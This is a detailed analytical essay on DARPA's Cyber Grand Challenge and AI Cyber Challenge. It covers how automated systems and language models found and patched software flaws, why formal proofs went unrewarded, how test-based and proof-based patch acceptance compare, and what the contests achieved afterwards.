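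The mixer, which splices inputs together, was surprisingly effective. Suppose a game asks for the player's name, then sets a maze, then shows a high-score screen where a very long name causes an overflow. If one input solves the maze with a short name and another has a long name but fails in the maze, splicing them triggers the flaw without a solver or any understanding of mazes. Trail of Bits traced the origins of its crashes in the qualifying event and found that most began as recorded network traffic, which then passed through the fuzzer, a symbolic executor and the fuzzer again.

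Recorded traffic was sometimes hard to reuse. For example, if a program gave each user a random login token, a replayed conversation would fail at the login. GrammaTech's modified AFL compared the recorded replies with the new ones, guessed which characters were the token and replaced them with the current token. If the program then ran code it had not run before, the guess was probably right.

Under the scoring rule, a crash could earn points even if an attacker couldn't exploit it, so Cyberdyne's developers wanted the shallow flaws first. They found most of these within 30 minutes by keeping a deliberately coarse record of code coverage, which left fewer inputs to work on. Finding deeper flaws required a precise record.

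### Language models join the search

Symbolic execution had a much smaller role in AIxCC, where Zhang and colleagues list it for only one of the seven finalists, Team Atlanta. Language models took over much of the work of getting past difficult checks.

In a typical system, a language model read the code using static-analysis tools and a list of functions that often cause trouble. It proposed possible flaws, and a further step removed the unlikely ones. An AI agent then tried to write an input that reached the suspect code and made it crash. Some teams used separate agents for reaching the code and crashing it. Failed inputs also went to the fuzzer, since a few random changes might make them work. In some systems, the fuzzer sent back inputs that had reached the suspect code without crashing it.

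Teams also used language models to produce ordinary starting inputs for the fuzzer. They all had the models write Python scripts to generate the inputs, probably because a script can compress data or calculate a length field exactly, while a model writing raw bytes would often get these wrong.

To estimate how much the models added, Zhang and colleagues ran a parallel fuzzer without them. They gave it 16 processor cores for each harness that could reach a planted flaw, and up to six hours. They repeated this three times and counted a flaw as found if any run succeeded.

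| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by the fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Missed by the fuzzer, found by a competing system | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the fuzzer had only the relevant harnesses to run, while the 22 extra flaws are the combined total of seven systems with much larger budgets. But All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain used only parallel fuzzing and language models to find flaws, and it found several that the fuzzer had missed. This is good evidence that the language models made a real difference.

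Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that supplied a recent set of code changes. A fuzzer gains little from seeing the changes unless it is built to target particular code, but a language model can read them and work out what input would reach the changed code. In some cases the model had to follow calls made through function pointers, which don't name the function that will run.

Models also wrote inputs in formats that random mutation almost never produces, such as a PDF with an embedded form or a valid Excel file. Reaching other flaws required handling URL encoding, Unicode conversion or zlib compression. Changing one byte of compressed data usually ruins the whole file, but a script can make the change before compressing the data.

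Cryptography was harder. Both C flaws that nobody found were in the file-transfer tool curl, behind calculations such as AES encryption, and the models kept getting the intermediate steps wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a tool check those steps. A PDFBox harness caused a different problem, because four of its six planted flaws made the program run for too long and the other two exhausted its memory. Timeouts look much alike, and one that is easy to trigger can stop the search before it reaches the next.

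Language models were also unreliable at recognizing when a reported flaw did not exist. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits accepted a bug report only if it matched one of their own PoVs, so they had no way to reject a false report. Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on a language model's judgement and got nine and ten of the 13 reports right, respectively, compared with the eight they would have got right by accepting every report.

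### What the rules discouraged

The research institute SRI (2025) ranks the main ways of checking software by effort and coverage. From lowest to highest on both, they are testing, type checking, static analysis, model checking and theorem proving. Model checking examines every state a system can reach. Theorem proving can cover an unlimited number of states, but often needs a person to guide it. Zhang and colleagues list neither model checking nor theorem proving among the techniques the seven AIxCC finalists used.

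The simplest explanation is that DARPA did not reward proofs of safety. Under the CGC rules, machines were to ["prove the existence of flaws"]. Every program contained at least one flaw, so a claim that an original program was safe would always have been false. A machine could have proved a repaired program safe, but it would have scored no higher than with an unproved repair that nobody broke. In AIxCC, eight of the 48 scored challenges had no planted flaw, but a proof that one of them had no flaws would have earned nothing.

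The lack of specifications explains less of why formal proof lost. Nobody can prove that a program does its job without a statement of what the job is, and the CGC machines received only compiled code. But *memory safety*, the property that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use, is much the same for every program, so teams could have tried to prove it without a specification from DARPA.

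Partial proofs also earned no points. A machine that proved 95% of a program's memory accesses safe had nothing to submit, but finding a single bad access could earn it the points for a proof of vulnerability. Prover developers usually advance by handling a few more cases each month, and neither contest rewarded this progress.

Proof did have indirect value in general hardening. In the qualifying event, Trail of Bits used a repair method that initially treated every memory access as needing a runtime check, then removed the check from any access that was "provably safe". Each proof made the repaired program faster, and the performance score rewarded speed.

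The method repaired flaws that the machine had never found, and Trail of Bits ranked fourth for security. But the median increase in processor time was 76% in the official measurements, while the company's own tests had shown only 33% for its slowest method. Trail of Bits had expected a score of 106, enough for second place, but received 21.36 and placed ninth.

Trail of Bits did not think hardening had to slow programs so much. It blamed the process of translating them into another form and back, along with its own mistaken measurements. The final partly supports that view. According to *Xandra*, a paper on the second-placed machine, Xandra ranked first in security and second in availability. GrammaTech had planned to equip its machine with PEASOUP, a general protection system for compiled programs. The rules penalised slow programs, so hardening was worthwhile only if it didn't slow them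 much.

### What the technology could not do

Constraint solvers are formal tools. Brooks (2017), in *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques*, notes that program verification tools often use them too. Bug finding and verification differ in how many answers they need from the solver.

In an example from Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, a program copies *n* bytes into a space that holds 32, but only if *n* is below 100, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 15 and a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. Only 17 meets all three conditions. A tool can use a solver to show that no *n* above 32 meets them, which proves that the copy can't overflow on this path, however many inputs lead to it.

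A search for flaws can stop at the first path where the solver finds a bad input, but to prove safety the solver must rule out bad inputs on every path. In the program with 100 characters, each extra character doubles the number of paths, so doubling the time lets a simple path-by-path proof cover only one more character.

Time limits can therefore explain only part of formal proof's weaker showing. A program might stay in play for only about 75 minutes in the CGC final, and AIxCC gave systems six or 12 hours for each challenge, with answers losing value over that time. More time would have helped a prover that was nearly finished, but it would have made little difference to one that faced 2^100 paths.

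Provers can avoid listing paths by reasoning about all of them together. Value-set analysis does this by tracking ranges of values, but the ranges are often too wide. Its 130 false alarms, roughly one per program, marked safe operations that it could not prove safe. Someone would have had to resolve those cases by another method before claiming that the programs had no such flaws.

Compiled code adds another difficulty, because a program may calculate where to jump next while it runs. If an analysis misses one possible destination, it may miss all the code beyond it. Nearly eight years after the CGC qualifying event, Bockenek (2023), in *Low-Level Static Analysis for Memory Usage and Control Flow Recovery*, judged that automatic methods such as model checking still could not handle many interesting functions in compiled code. Interactive theorem proving can do more, but it needs human guidance,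 which both contests banned.

The technology was therefore probably a greater obstacle than the rules to proofs about whole programs in the CGC. Even if DARPA had offered a large prize for proofs of memory safety, it might have received none. The rules mattered more for small claims, such as the safety of one function, which existing tools could sometimes prove. In AIxCC the teams had source code, which removed the problems of analyzing compiled programs, but the projects had up to 4.9 million lines. AI systems have since become much better at writing machine-checked proofs, so the technological obstacle would be smaller in a contest held now.

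### Rules that would make proof worth attempting

The most important change would be to include programs with no known flaw and accept either an input that breaks the stated property or a proof that no such input exists. Entrants should not know in advance which answer is right. Teams that specialise in search or in proof could then compete on the same programs, and a prover would have true statements to prove.

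Partial credit for proofs would probably do more to encourage formal proof than a bigger prize for a complete one. Suppose that, for the same effort, a team has a 50% chance of finding a PoV worth 2 points or a 5% chance of finishing a proof. Trying for the PoV earns 1 point on average, so a finished proof would have to be worth 20 points to be as attractive. If the organisers awarded points for each function proved safe, a team could score long before it finished the whole proof. The organisers would have to choose the functions, or entrants would collect points for hundreds of trivial ones.

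The first round could use a general property such as memory safety, which needs no separate specification for each program. Later rounds could also specify what particular programs must do. A proof's score should not fall by the hour, because the proof will be just as valid next month, and the organisers could easily set a separate deadline for proofs weeks after the search ends. A performance score is worth keeping because it rewards teams that use proofs to remove unnecessary checks.

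For the drone that must stay two metres from people, an entrant could submit either a wind that pushes it too close or a proof that no wind below ten metres per second can do so. A proof that covered winds only up to six metres per second would earn partial credit. If another entrant then found a dangerous wind of eight metres per second, both answers would be right, and the organisers would know that the drone stops being safe somewhere between six and eight metres per second.

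## Accepting a machine-written fix on tests or on proof

AIxCC's referee accepted patches based on tests. The tests needed no human judgement, but tests of this kind let many wrong patches through. A proof would stop most of those if someone first wrote down exactly what the patch had to achieve, which is surprisingly hard even for a missing bounds check.

### How AIxCC accepted a patch

A patch in the AIxCC final had to apply, build, pass the project's functionality tests and stop every team's PoVs for the flaw. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers also replayed PoVs of their own.

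One patch can fix several flaws, so the organisers also needed a rule for which patches to credit. They credited the smallest set of patches that together fixed all the flaws, and broke ties in favour of patches that fixed fewer flaws. Suppose a team submits patch A for flaws 1 and 2, patch B for flaws 2 and 3, and patch C for flaw 3. Two patches are enough, either A and B or A and C. The referee credits A and C, and counts B as an inaccurate submission even though it works.

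This mattered in shadowsocks, a network tool in which the same over-read occurred at five places in one long function. Some systems recognised the pattern and fixed all five with one patch, including places for which they had no PoV. A team that then submitted a separate patch for one of the five would have lowered its accuracy.

### What the tests let through

After the event, Zhang and colleagues ran two fairly simple patching agents on the final's flaws, and the results show how often such checks mislead. The agents were Claude Code, a general coding agent, and a small patching agent from Team Atlanta's system. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and both received a working PoV and the sanitizer's report. Each agent ran three times on each flaw. Two reviewers then independently checked by hand each patch that built, stopped the PoV and passed the functionality tests.

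Zhang and colleagues report that reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code (37.7%) and 26 of 57 from the other agent (45.6%), but these seem to be counts of flaws rather than patches. The remaining 33 and 31 exactly match the numbers of flaws that, according to the study, each agent patched correctly in at least one run. If so, a flaw with one right patch and two wrong ones counts as a success, and the share of individual patches that were wrong may have been higher.

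Some of the rejected patches only suppressed a symptom. PDFBox had flaws that made it loop forever, and the agents capped the number of passes instead of correcting the loop. Other patches were incomplete, such as one that hardened PDFBox's XML parser but left out a critical security setting. In the image library libavif, a patch removed the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours along their edges. In systemd, a patch deleted a call that released memory, causing a memory leak. A few mistakes came from a lack of domain knowledge. Wireshark's code handles both the length stated in a packet and the length the program has verified, and some patches relied on the wrong one.

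The study also gives a "patch accuracy" for each contest system, including 83.8% for Team Atlanta's and 79.2% for Trail of Bits'. These figures come from the scoring rules, not from the same review. Those rules counted a patch as inaccurate if it did not apply, did not build, did not stop the PoVs or was redundant. The libavif patch with the wrong colours would have counted as accurate if no functionality test checked edges.

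Zhang and colleagues themselves cite the accuracy figures as a sign that most contest systems wrote fewer semantically wrong patches than the two agents. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) seem to make the same mistake in *PatchBench* when they write that 16% to 38% of the patches from Team Atlanta and Claude Code passed every automatic check and were still wrong. The 16% is apparently 100% minus 83.8%. The study reports no manual review of the patches the contest accepted, so their error rate is unknown. It may be lower than the agents', because the contest replayed attacks from seven teams.

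### Plausible patches since 2015

The finding that plausible patches are often wrong dates to 2015, when Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches reported for three early repair systems. Nearly all the patches were wrong, and most only deleted functionality. A deliberately crude tool that could only delete code did at least as well as the three systems.

Language models fix many more flaws than those systems did, but tests still overstate their success. When developers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test of what the program should now do with the input that used to crash it. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, collected 209 vulnerabilities with such tests and used the tests to check patches from three repair systems, each running on two models from 2025. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the PoV and passed the older tests, 1,250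 (42.3%) failed the developers' new ones. The researchers then read the other 1,702 and judged that 172 of them only got around a check. By that count, 48% of the 2,952 patches were wrong.

One of their cases is PHP's `range` function, which crashed on the call `range(9.9, '0')`. PHP allows this mixture of a number and a string, and the right answer is a list of ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. A machine-written patch made the function report an error instead. This stopped the crash, and the patch passed every older test because none of them covered this mixture.

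A new test can also be too strict. *PatchEval* (2025), another benchmark of real vulnerabilities, needed a revision in July 2026 because some of its tests accepted only one particular fix and rejected other valid patches. Yu and colleagues' 42.3% may include a few such cases, since developers sometimes write tests that require their preferred style of fix.

Shen and colleagues built stronger checks. They chose 213 flaws in C and C++ whose proper fix is somewhere other than where the program crashes, and moved them into newer versions of the code so that a model could not reproduce the historical patch from memory. They then fuzzed around each original PoV to produce more attacks. The patched program also had to give the same output on harmless inputs as a version they had repaired by hand. Across 11 agents, including the top three AIxCC systems rerun with newer models, 83.1% of patches stopped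 the original PoV, but the agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks.

| System | Stopped the original PoV | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol (general coding agent) | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Team Atlanta | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Trail of Bits | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| Theori | 46.5% | 29.6% |

Agents that patch wherever the crash occurs do badly on these flaws, so success rates on ordinary bugs should be higher. A fivefold increase in budget hardly helped Codex, which then solved 61.5%. About half of its plausible but wrong patches added a local check near the crash that other attacks could avoid. Systems also still delete functionality to fix bugs. Trail of Bits' system stopped an overflow in nDPI, a network traffic analyser, by removing the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

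When Shen and colleagues dropped the check that compares outputs, the share of tasks that appeared solved rose by 8.1 percentage points on average. They read all 18 Codex patches that only this check had rejected, and all were wrong. Even with the check in place, about 7% of the patches from Codex and Team Atlanta's system that passed every check left the underlying flaw partly unfixed.

A referee can also attack the patch. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) set one agent to write a patch and another to break it with a different exploit for the same flaw. On 101 known vulnerabilities, the second agent succeeded in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the first exploit. Iranmanesh and colleagues point out that a failed attack shows only that a limited search found nothing.

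People write incomplete patches too. The Java library plexus-utils had a zip slip, a flaw that lets an archive write files outside the folder it is unpacked into. Its developers' 2016 fix checked only that each file's path began with the target folder's path. An archive unpacked into `/tmp/x/target` could still write into `/tmp/x/target_EVIL`, whose path begins with the same characters. The developers took more than nine years to require a separator after the folder's name. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists other incomplete fixes in PyYAML, Pillow and Django. A survey by Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025), *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair*, cites an estimate that about 12% of security patches are defective, 7% because they don't fully fix the flaw and 5% because they add a new one. A machine's error rate should be compared with that 12% rather than with zero, allowing for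 the different ways of counting.

### What a proof about a patch has to state

Consider about the simplest vulnerability there is, a missing bounds check, and its patch:

```
get(a, n, i):            # a holds n items
    return a[i]

get_patched(a, n, i):
    if i < 0 or i >= n: return error
    return a[i]
```

A proof that the patch is correct has at least two parts, which verification researchers call obligations:

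- **Safety:** for every `a`, `n` and `i`, whenever the patched function reads `a[j]`, 0 ≤ `j` < `n`.
- **Preservation:** for every `a`, `n` and `i` with 0 ≤ `i` < `n`, `get_patched(a, n, i)` = `get(a, n, i)`.

These exclude the usual bad patches. A patch that blocked only the index used in the PoV would violate safety at every other bad index. A patch that tested `i > n` instead of `i >= n` would violate safety only at `i = n`, which a test suite could easily miss. A patch that always returned an error would satisfy safety but violate preservation.

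Preservation can be too weak for real flaws. It covers only inputs that were safe before the patch, which excludes the mixed arguments that crashed PHP's `range`. The patch that reports an error would probably satisfy both obligations, although it contradicts PHP's documentation.

The preservation test can also be too strict. One example is a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler should have packed long lists of arguments into an array, but in one case it used the wrong limit and left them unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated the first argument as the packed array, which usually caused an out-of-range read. If the first argument was itself an array, mruby kept running with the wrong arguments instead of crashing. A correct patch has to change the output in that case, so it would fail the preservation test. Shen and colleagues describe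 this flaw and found the "safe patch" conditions of two earlier tools too restrictive for valid security fixes.

A contest with planted flaws can avoid both problems because its organisers already have a correct version of each program. They can require a patched program to give the same output as the correct version on every input the correct version accepts. This would reject the PHP patch and accept the right one for mruby. It could also reject a good patch whose output differs harmlessly, so the organisers should say in advance which outputs matter.

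### Tools for each obligation

*Bounded model checking* suits the safety obligation. The tool unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, turns the program into a formula and uses a constraint solver to search for an input that causes a bad read. If the solver shows that none exists, the program is safe on every run within the limit. A result for 100 passes through a loop does not cover the 101st, unless the tool also proves that the loop never runs more than 100 times. The result also assumes that the tool models library and system calls accurately. `get_patched` has no loop and makes no calls, so the result would cover every run of this function.

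*Equivalence checking* is well suited to showing that a patch preserves existing behaviour. The tool gives two versions of a program the same unknown input and uses a solver to look for a value on which their outputs differ. This works best when the patch changes only a few lines. If the patch reorganises a loop, a person may have to explain how the old and new loops correspond. The check assumes that the version used for comparison is right, at least on the inputs being compared.

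Some repair tools already use a solver to check their patches. *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Hu et al., 2025) describes one, ExtractFix, which checks whether the patched program can still violate a given security constraint.

Verifiers such as Dafny can prove both obligations together, and can also fix what should happen on bad input. In Dafny, the patched function might be:

```
method Get(a: array<int>, i: int) returns (ok: bool, v: int)
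  ensures ok <==> 0 <= i < a.Length
  ensures ok ==> v == a[i]
{
  if 0 <= i < a.Length { return true, a[i]; }
  return false, 0;
}
```

Dafny automatically checks that every array access is safe. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the result must satisfy. The first requires the function to succeed exactly when the index is in range, and the second requires it to return the right item when it succeeds.

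Verus does a similar job for Rust programs. Its specifications are "ghost code", which the compiler leaves out of the finished program (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to a solver, while in Lean the author builds the proof in explicit steps, according to *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that covers all three languages. All three approaches depend on the checking software being sound and on callers respecting any stated conditions on the input. Dafny and Verus users also have to trust the solver.

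Companies use this kind of verification. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that Amazon has used Dafny for the logic that authorises requests to its cloud services, and Intel has used it for encryption libraries. But none of the three tools works on C code. To use one on an AIxCC patch, an entrant would have to translate the C code and then persuade the referee that the translation was faithful. A verifier built for C would avoid the translation.

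### How well AI systems write verified code

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. For most tasks the models had five attempts, and they saw the error messages from each failure. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Each language had a different set of tasks, so the gaps do not measure the effect of language alone. Adding an English description of the task made no significant difference, presumably because the specification already contained what the model needed.

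Proving existing Dafny code correct was easier, and the best result on that task had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports solving 725 of the 782 problems (92.7%) in DafnyBench, a standard collection for this task, and a 6.5-point improvement over the previous best. That improvement seems inconsistent with the earlier 96%, so the two groups of researchers probably counted differently or gave the models different help.

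The 2025 rates are already old, and current models should do considerably better, especially in Lean. Program size is a bigger reason for caution, because most of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks ask for a single function, while many AIxCC flaws depended on code spread across several files.

### How a proved patch can still be wrong

The most common problem is a weak specification. If the second `ensures` line were deleted from the Dafny example, a function that reports success and always returns 0 would pass. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness on a large scale. The study reproduced a published method in which a model solves small programming problems in Dafny and the verifier checks the result. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined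 specification. Another 3.4% had some other postcondition, which may or may not have been useful. The remaining 94.7% had none, so Dafny checked properties such as termination but not whether the program's answer was right.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every proof to refer to a specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. They warn that faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could explain some of these failures. But a specification can easily name the right goal and define it badly. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] is proved correct.

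Entrants who want a prize have a reason to look for such gaps. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen the models' answers for ways around the proof, including Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. They also found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions. Some came from automatic translation, but others were written by people who had left out some of what they wanted.

A proof can also rest on a wrong model of the environment. Suppose a patch for a C program checks that `start + length <= n` before reading. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so a proof that uses them to show this check is enough would be sound if both numbers were non-negative. In C, a 32-bit unsigned sum wraps round to zero after 4,294,967,295. With `start` at 4,294,967,290 and `length` at 10, the sum is 4, and the check passes. The value of `n` may be wrong too. If `n` comes from the length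 field in an attacker's packet, as in the faulty Wireshark patches, a proof that every read stays below `n` does not make the reads safe.

The code around the proof may be faulty as well. In mruby, an agent added a check to one routine that read the arguments, but other routines with the same problem still read out of range. A proof about the first routine would have been valid but left the program vulnerable. Connecting verified code to ordinary software also causes failures. In one of Vempaty and colleagues' experiments, 283 of 9,731 verified programs were never tested because they did not compile to Python or the researchers could not connect them to the test harness.

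### Choosing what to leave to people

For a contest, the main advantage of proof is that the organisers can review one specification for each flaw and use it for every entrant. With tests, someone has to read every patch to know whether it is right. The organisers can also test the specification before the contest on the reference patch and a few bad ones, such as a patch that always returns an error.

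The bounds-check example applies only partly to the drone that must stay two metres from people. The safety obligation is easy to write: in any wind below ten metres per second, the drone must keep that distance. But preservation cannot require the same flight path, because a safer controller should fly differently. The organisers would instead have to specify which deliveries the drone must still complete, and how quickly.

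Combining methods of checking is probably the most practical choice for now. A referee could demand a proof of memory safety, which needs little specification, and use tests for everything else. Another option is to add an AI reviewer to the tests. In *EviRepair* (2026), a reviewing agent sees the patch and its test results but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote the patch, so that a persuasive explanation can't sway the verdict. Such a reviewer may catch mistakes that the tests miss, but it gives no guarantee.

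| Regime | What acceptance rules out | Main cost | Left to human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known PoVs and functionality tests, as in AIxCC | Failure on the inputs tried | A build and a test run per patch | Every patch |
| The same, with new attacks and output comparison | Many narrow fixes and changes in behaviour | A reference patch and, for Shen and colleagues, 20 minutes of fuzzing per flaw | Every patch, though with fewer errors to find |
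| Tests and an AI reviewer | Failure on the inputs tried, and errors the reviewer notices | Language model charges | Errors that the tests and the reviewer both miss |
| Bounded model checking | Any bad access within the loop limit | Solver time, which grows with the limit | The limit, the model of the environment and all other behaviour |
| Equivalence with a reference patch | Any difference in the compared outputs | Solver time, and hints when loops change | The reference patch and harmless differences |
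| Full proof in Dafny, Verus or Lean | Any violation of the specification | Writing the specification and proof, and translating C code | The specification, the translation and the surrounding code |
| Proof of memory safety, tests for behaviour | Any bad access in the proved code, and wrong output on tested inputs | A proof of one general property per patch | Behaviour that no test covers, and the proof's assumptions |

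## Measuring what a contest changed after it ended

DARPA listed three expected benefits of the CGC: expert-level security analysis and repair at machine speed, a lasting research community, and a public recording of machines competing. A sponsor can check for benefits like these by counting the tools still in use, the people and firms that stayed in the field, and the later studies that reuse the contest's data. Estimating how much of this would have happened without the contest is much harder.

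### What the CGC left behind

ForAllSecure went on to sell Mayhem as a commercial testing tool. The contest deserves only part of the credit, since Mayhem already worked on real software beforehand, but competing gave the developers a reason to automate the whole process.

The contest's effect on angr, the analysis framework underneath Shellphish's machine, is clearer. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, who developed angr, credit the contest with an "extreme improvement" in the framework's speed and reliability. Academic labs usually write software that works just long enough to produce a publishable result, but Shellphish's machine had to run for about ten hours with nobody to restart it, so the team had to adopt continuous testing and issue tracking. Other labs and companies have since built on the improved angr. The developers give no before-and-after figures, but their explanation is plausible.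 They also warn that the stress and exhaustion of such a contest are unsustainable as a normal way of working.

The research community lasted too. At least three of the seven AIxCC finalists had links to the CGC. Shellphish and Trail of Bits entered both contests, and Theori's Tyler Nighswander says in a podcast episode, DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), that he was on the team that won the CGC in 2016.

Researchers also reused the CGC's programs to benchmark tools such as Driller and QSYM. The usual complaint is that the programs were too simple. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues note that the qualifying programs needed no outside libraries, that most were small, and that DARPA had compiled nearly all of them without optimisation. These traits helped Ramblr, their tool for turning compiled programs back into an editable form, and they don't recommend it for large real programs. A sponsor who counts the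 papers that use a benchmark should therefore also check how many of the tools in them worked on other programs.

### What the AIxCC systems found later

DARPA planned for reuse from the start of AIxCC. According to DARPA, teams had to agree to release their systems as open source before they could accept prizes or compete in the final. Four teams released theirs on the day of the results, and all seven had done so by late September 2025. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, then offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on software that matters to critical infrastructure.

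Cybersecurity Dive reports that this paid bug hunt ended in March 2026 with 83 flaws found in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. DARPA awarded $830,000 of the money. The outlet says a team could earn at most $10,000 per project, but the total awarded is exactly $10,000 per flaw, so DARPA may have paid by the flaw. The difference matters to anyone copying the scheme because paying by the flaw encourages teams to concentrate on one weak project, and a cap per project encourages them to spread out.

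Several teams have published or reported their own totals. The figures for Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug come from Woeste.

| Who | Flaws | Projects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finalists, paid bug hunt | 83 | More than 30 | $830,000 in prizes |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 26 | 43 confirmed, 36 fixed |
| Team Atlanta | 25 | 16 | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | Linux kernel and others | Not given |

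Adding the rows together would probably count some flaws twice, because the teams were working on their own campaigns while the bug hunt was open.

FuzzingBrain, which came fourth in AIxCC as All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, has the most detailed record. The team puts its false-positive rate below 5%, based on its own checks. By February 2026, maintainers had confirmed 69% of the reports, and the rest were still open. Not all the fixed flaws endangered users. Of the six the team lists in CUPS, the printing system, two have names like `fuzz_array`, which suggests that the mistake was in test code. Others mattered a good deal, including an overflow in simdutf, a text-conversion library that Node.js and many other projects depend on.

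The team also departed from the contest's setup. It had a language model write new harnesses, then ran a fuzzer on them, typically for 20 hours or more per target. AIxCC had supplied the harnesses, so FuzzingBrain's later success depended partly on a skill the contest had not measured.

### Why adoption has been slow

The published code was still hard to use. Chin and colleagues found that the systems depended on the contest's defunct cloud platform, and that each team had built its own version of the same supporting services, such as tracking what it spent on language models. They also found that researchers could not take one part out of a system, such as a good fuzzer, and combine it with another team's patcher. Team Atlanta's winning system needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 terabytes of storage.

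Chin and colleagues' survey shows that four of the seven teams had published either a version of their system that runs locally or instructions for running one, and Trail of Bits has a laptop version of its system, Buttercup. Their conclusion that outsiders can hardly use the systems is therefore a little harsh, though it fits the other three teams' systems better, including the winner's.

The repair took about eight person-days, in which Chin and colleagues moved three bug-finding parts of Team Atlanta's system to their local framework, OSS-CRS. Several of these researchers had been on Team Atlanta, so an outsider would need longer. They then ran the moved parts on eight projects for up to a day each, with a $50 limit on language model charges per project. These runs found ten new bugs, three of them serious. At the time of writing, maintainers had fixed three of the ten and confirmed one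 more. If DARPA had paid for this work before the final, others could have used the winning system on the day of its release.

OSS-CRS now has a permanent host, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which is part of the Linux Foundation. OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain's system and has set up a working group on cyber reasoning systems.

Companies that run critical infrastructure have been harder to reach than programmers. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some don't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some think their own staff are good enough, and others are interested but can't get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, through the US health department, but it had to build an entirely new system. The devices' software usually comes as compiled code, which the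 CGC covered but AIxCC did not.

Maintainers' time is the scarcest resource. According to Chin and colleagues, the curl project stopped paying for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. FFmpeg's maintainers criticised Google for sending valid bug reports without patches. Even an accepted patch may take a long time to reach users. Anthropic warns in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) that the fix for a flaw in EDK II, the code underneath most server firmware, could take months to reach the machines that need it. A sponsor should therefore count fixes that have reached users, or at least fixes that maintainers have merged, and treat the number of reported flaws as a measure of activity.

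### What the contests cost

The CGC's prizes totaled about $9 million, including the finalists' preparation money. DARPA also funded seven teams from the start, built an operating system and gave each finalist 64 powerful servers.

DARPA's published prizes for AIxCC add up to $29.5 million, while Woeste puts the prize pot at $30.5 million. DARPA says Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in language model credits for the final. If DARPA paid out every prize, the prizes, the credits and the $830,000 from the bug hunt total at least $31 million, excluding salaries at DARPA and at the more than 100 organisations that worked on the contest.

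CyberScoop reports that all three winning teams planned to put most of their prize money back into research, so some of it has presumably stayed in the field.

Dividing $31 million by the 83 flaws from the bug hunt gives more than $370,000 per flaw, which is far too much to pay for bug fixes alone. The contest was worth its cost only if the systems keep finding flaws for years or if it advanced the whole field.

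### What general-purpose models do without the contest

AIxCC's effect is hard to isolate because general-purpose language models were improving quickly at the same time. The best evidence for 2025 comes from the laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues. Claude Code, given working PoVs, patched 33 of the planted flaws for about $120 in model charges. The contest systems together patched 43, and they had to find the flaws themselves. They fixed 16 that neither Claude Code nor Team Atlanta's small agent fixed, but missed nine that at least one of those two did. So at the time of the final, the specialised systems were ahead, but not by much in repair.

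That lead didn't last. In Shen and colleagues' 2026 tests, the general agent Codex repaired more flaws than an updated version of Team Atlanta's system. The AI companies' results on real software have since become much larger than anything the finalists have reported:

- Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, reports that British government departments found hundreds of flaws by using the most advanced models.
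- OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes one automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them. Each flaw would let an ordinary user of a computer gain higher privileges. The run cost $1.2 million in model charges, or about $1,270 per flaw.

Even Trail of Bits now does some of this work with general tools. In Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*, the company describes a week in which its engineers used Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI security model, on 19 open-source projects. They proposed 64 sets of changes, and maintainers had already accepted 37. In one case the model had only a goal, to find bugs that an attacker could exploit remotely, and no instructions on how. It set up sanitizers, starting inputs and a dozen or so harnesses in under a day. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its experts would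 have needed two to three weeks. The model had arrived at much the same method as the AIxCC finalists, which suggests that they had chosen well, and also that later models could get there without a contest. (It may have learned some of this from the finalists' published work.)

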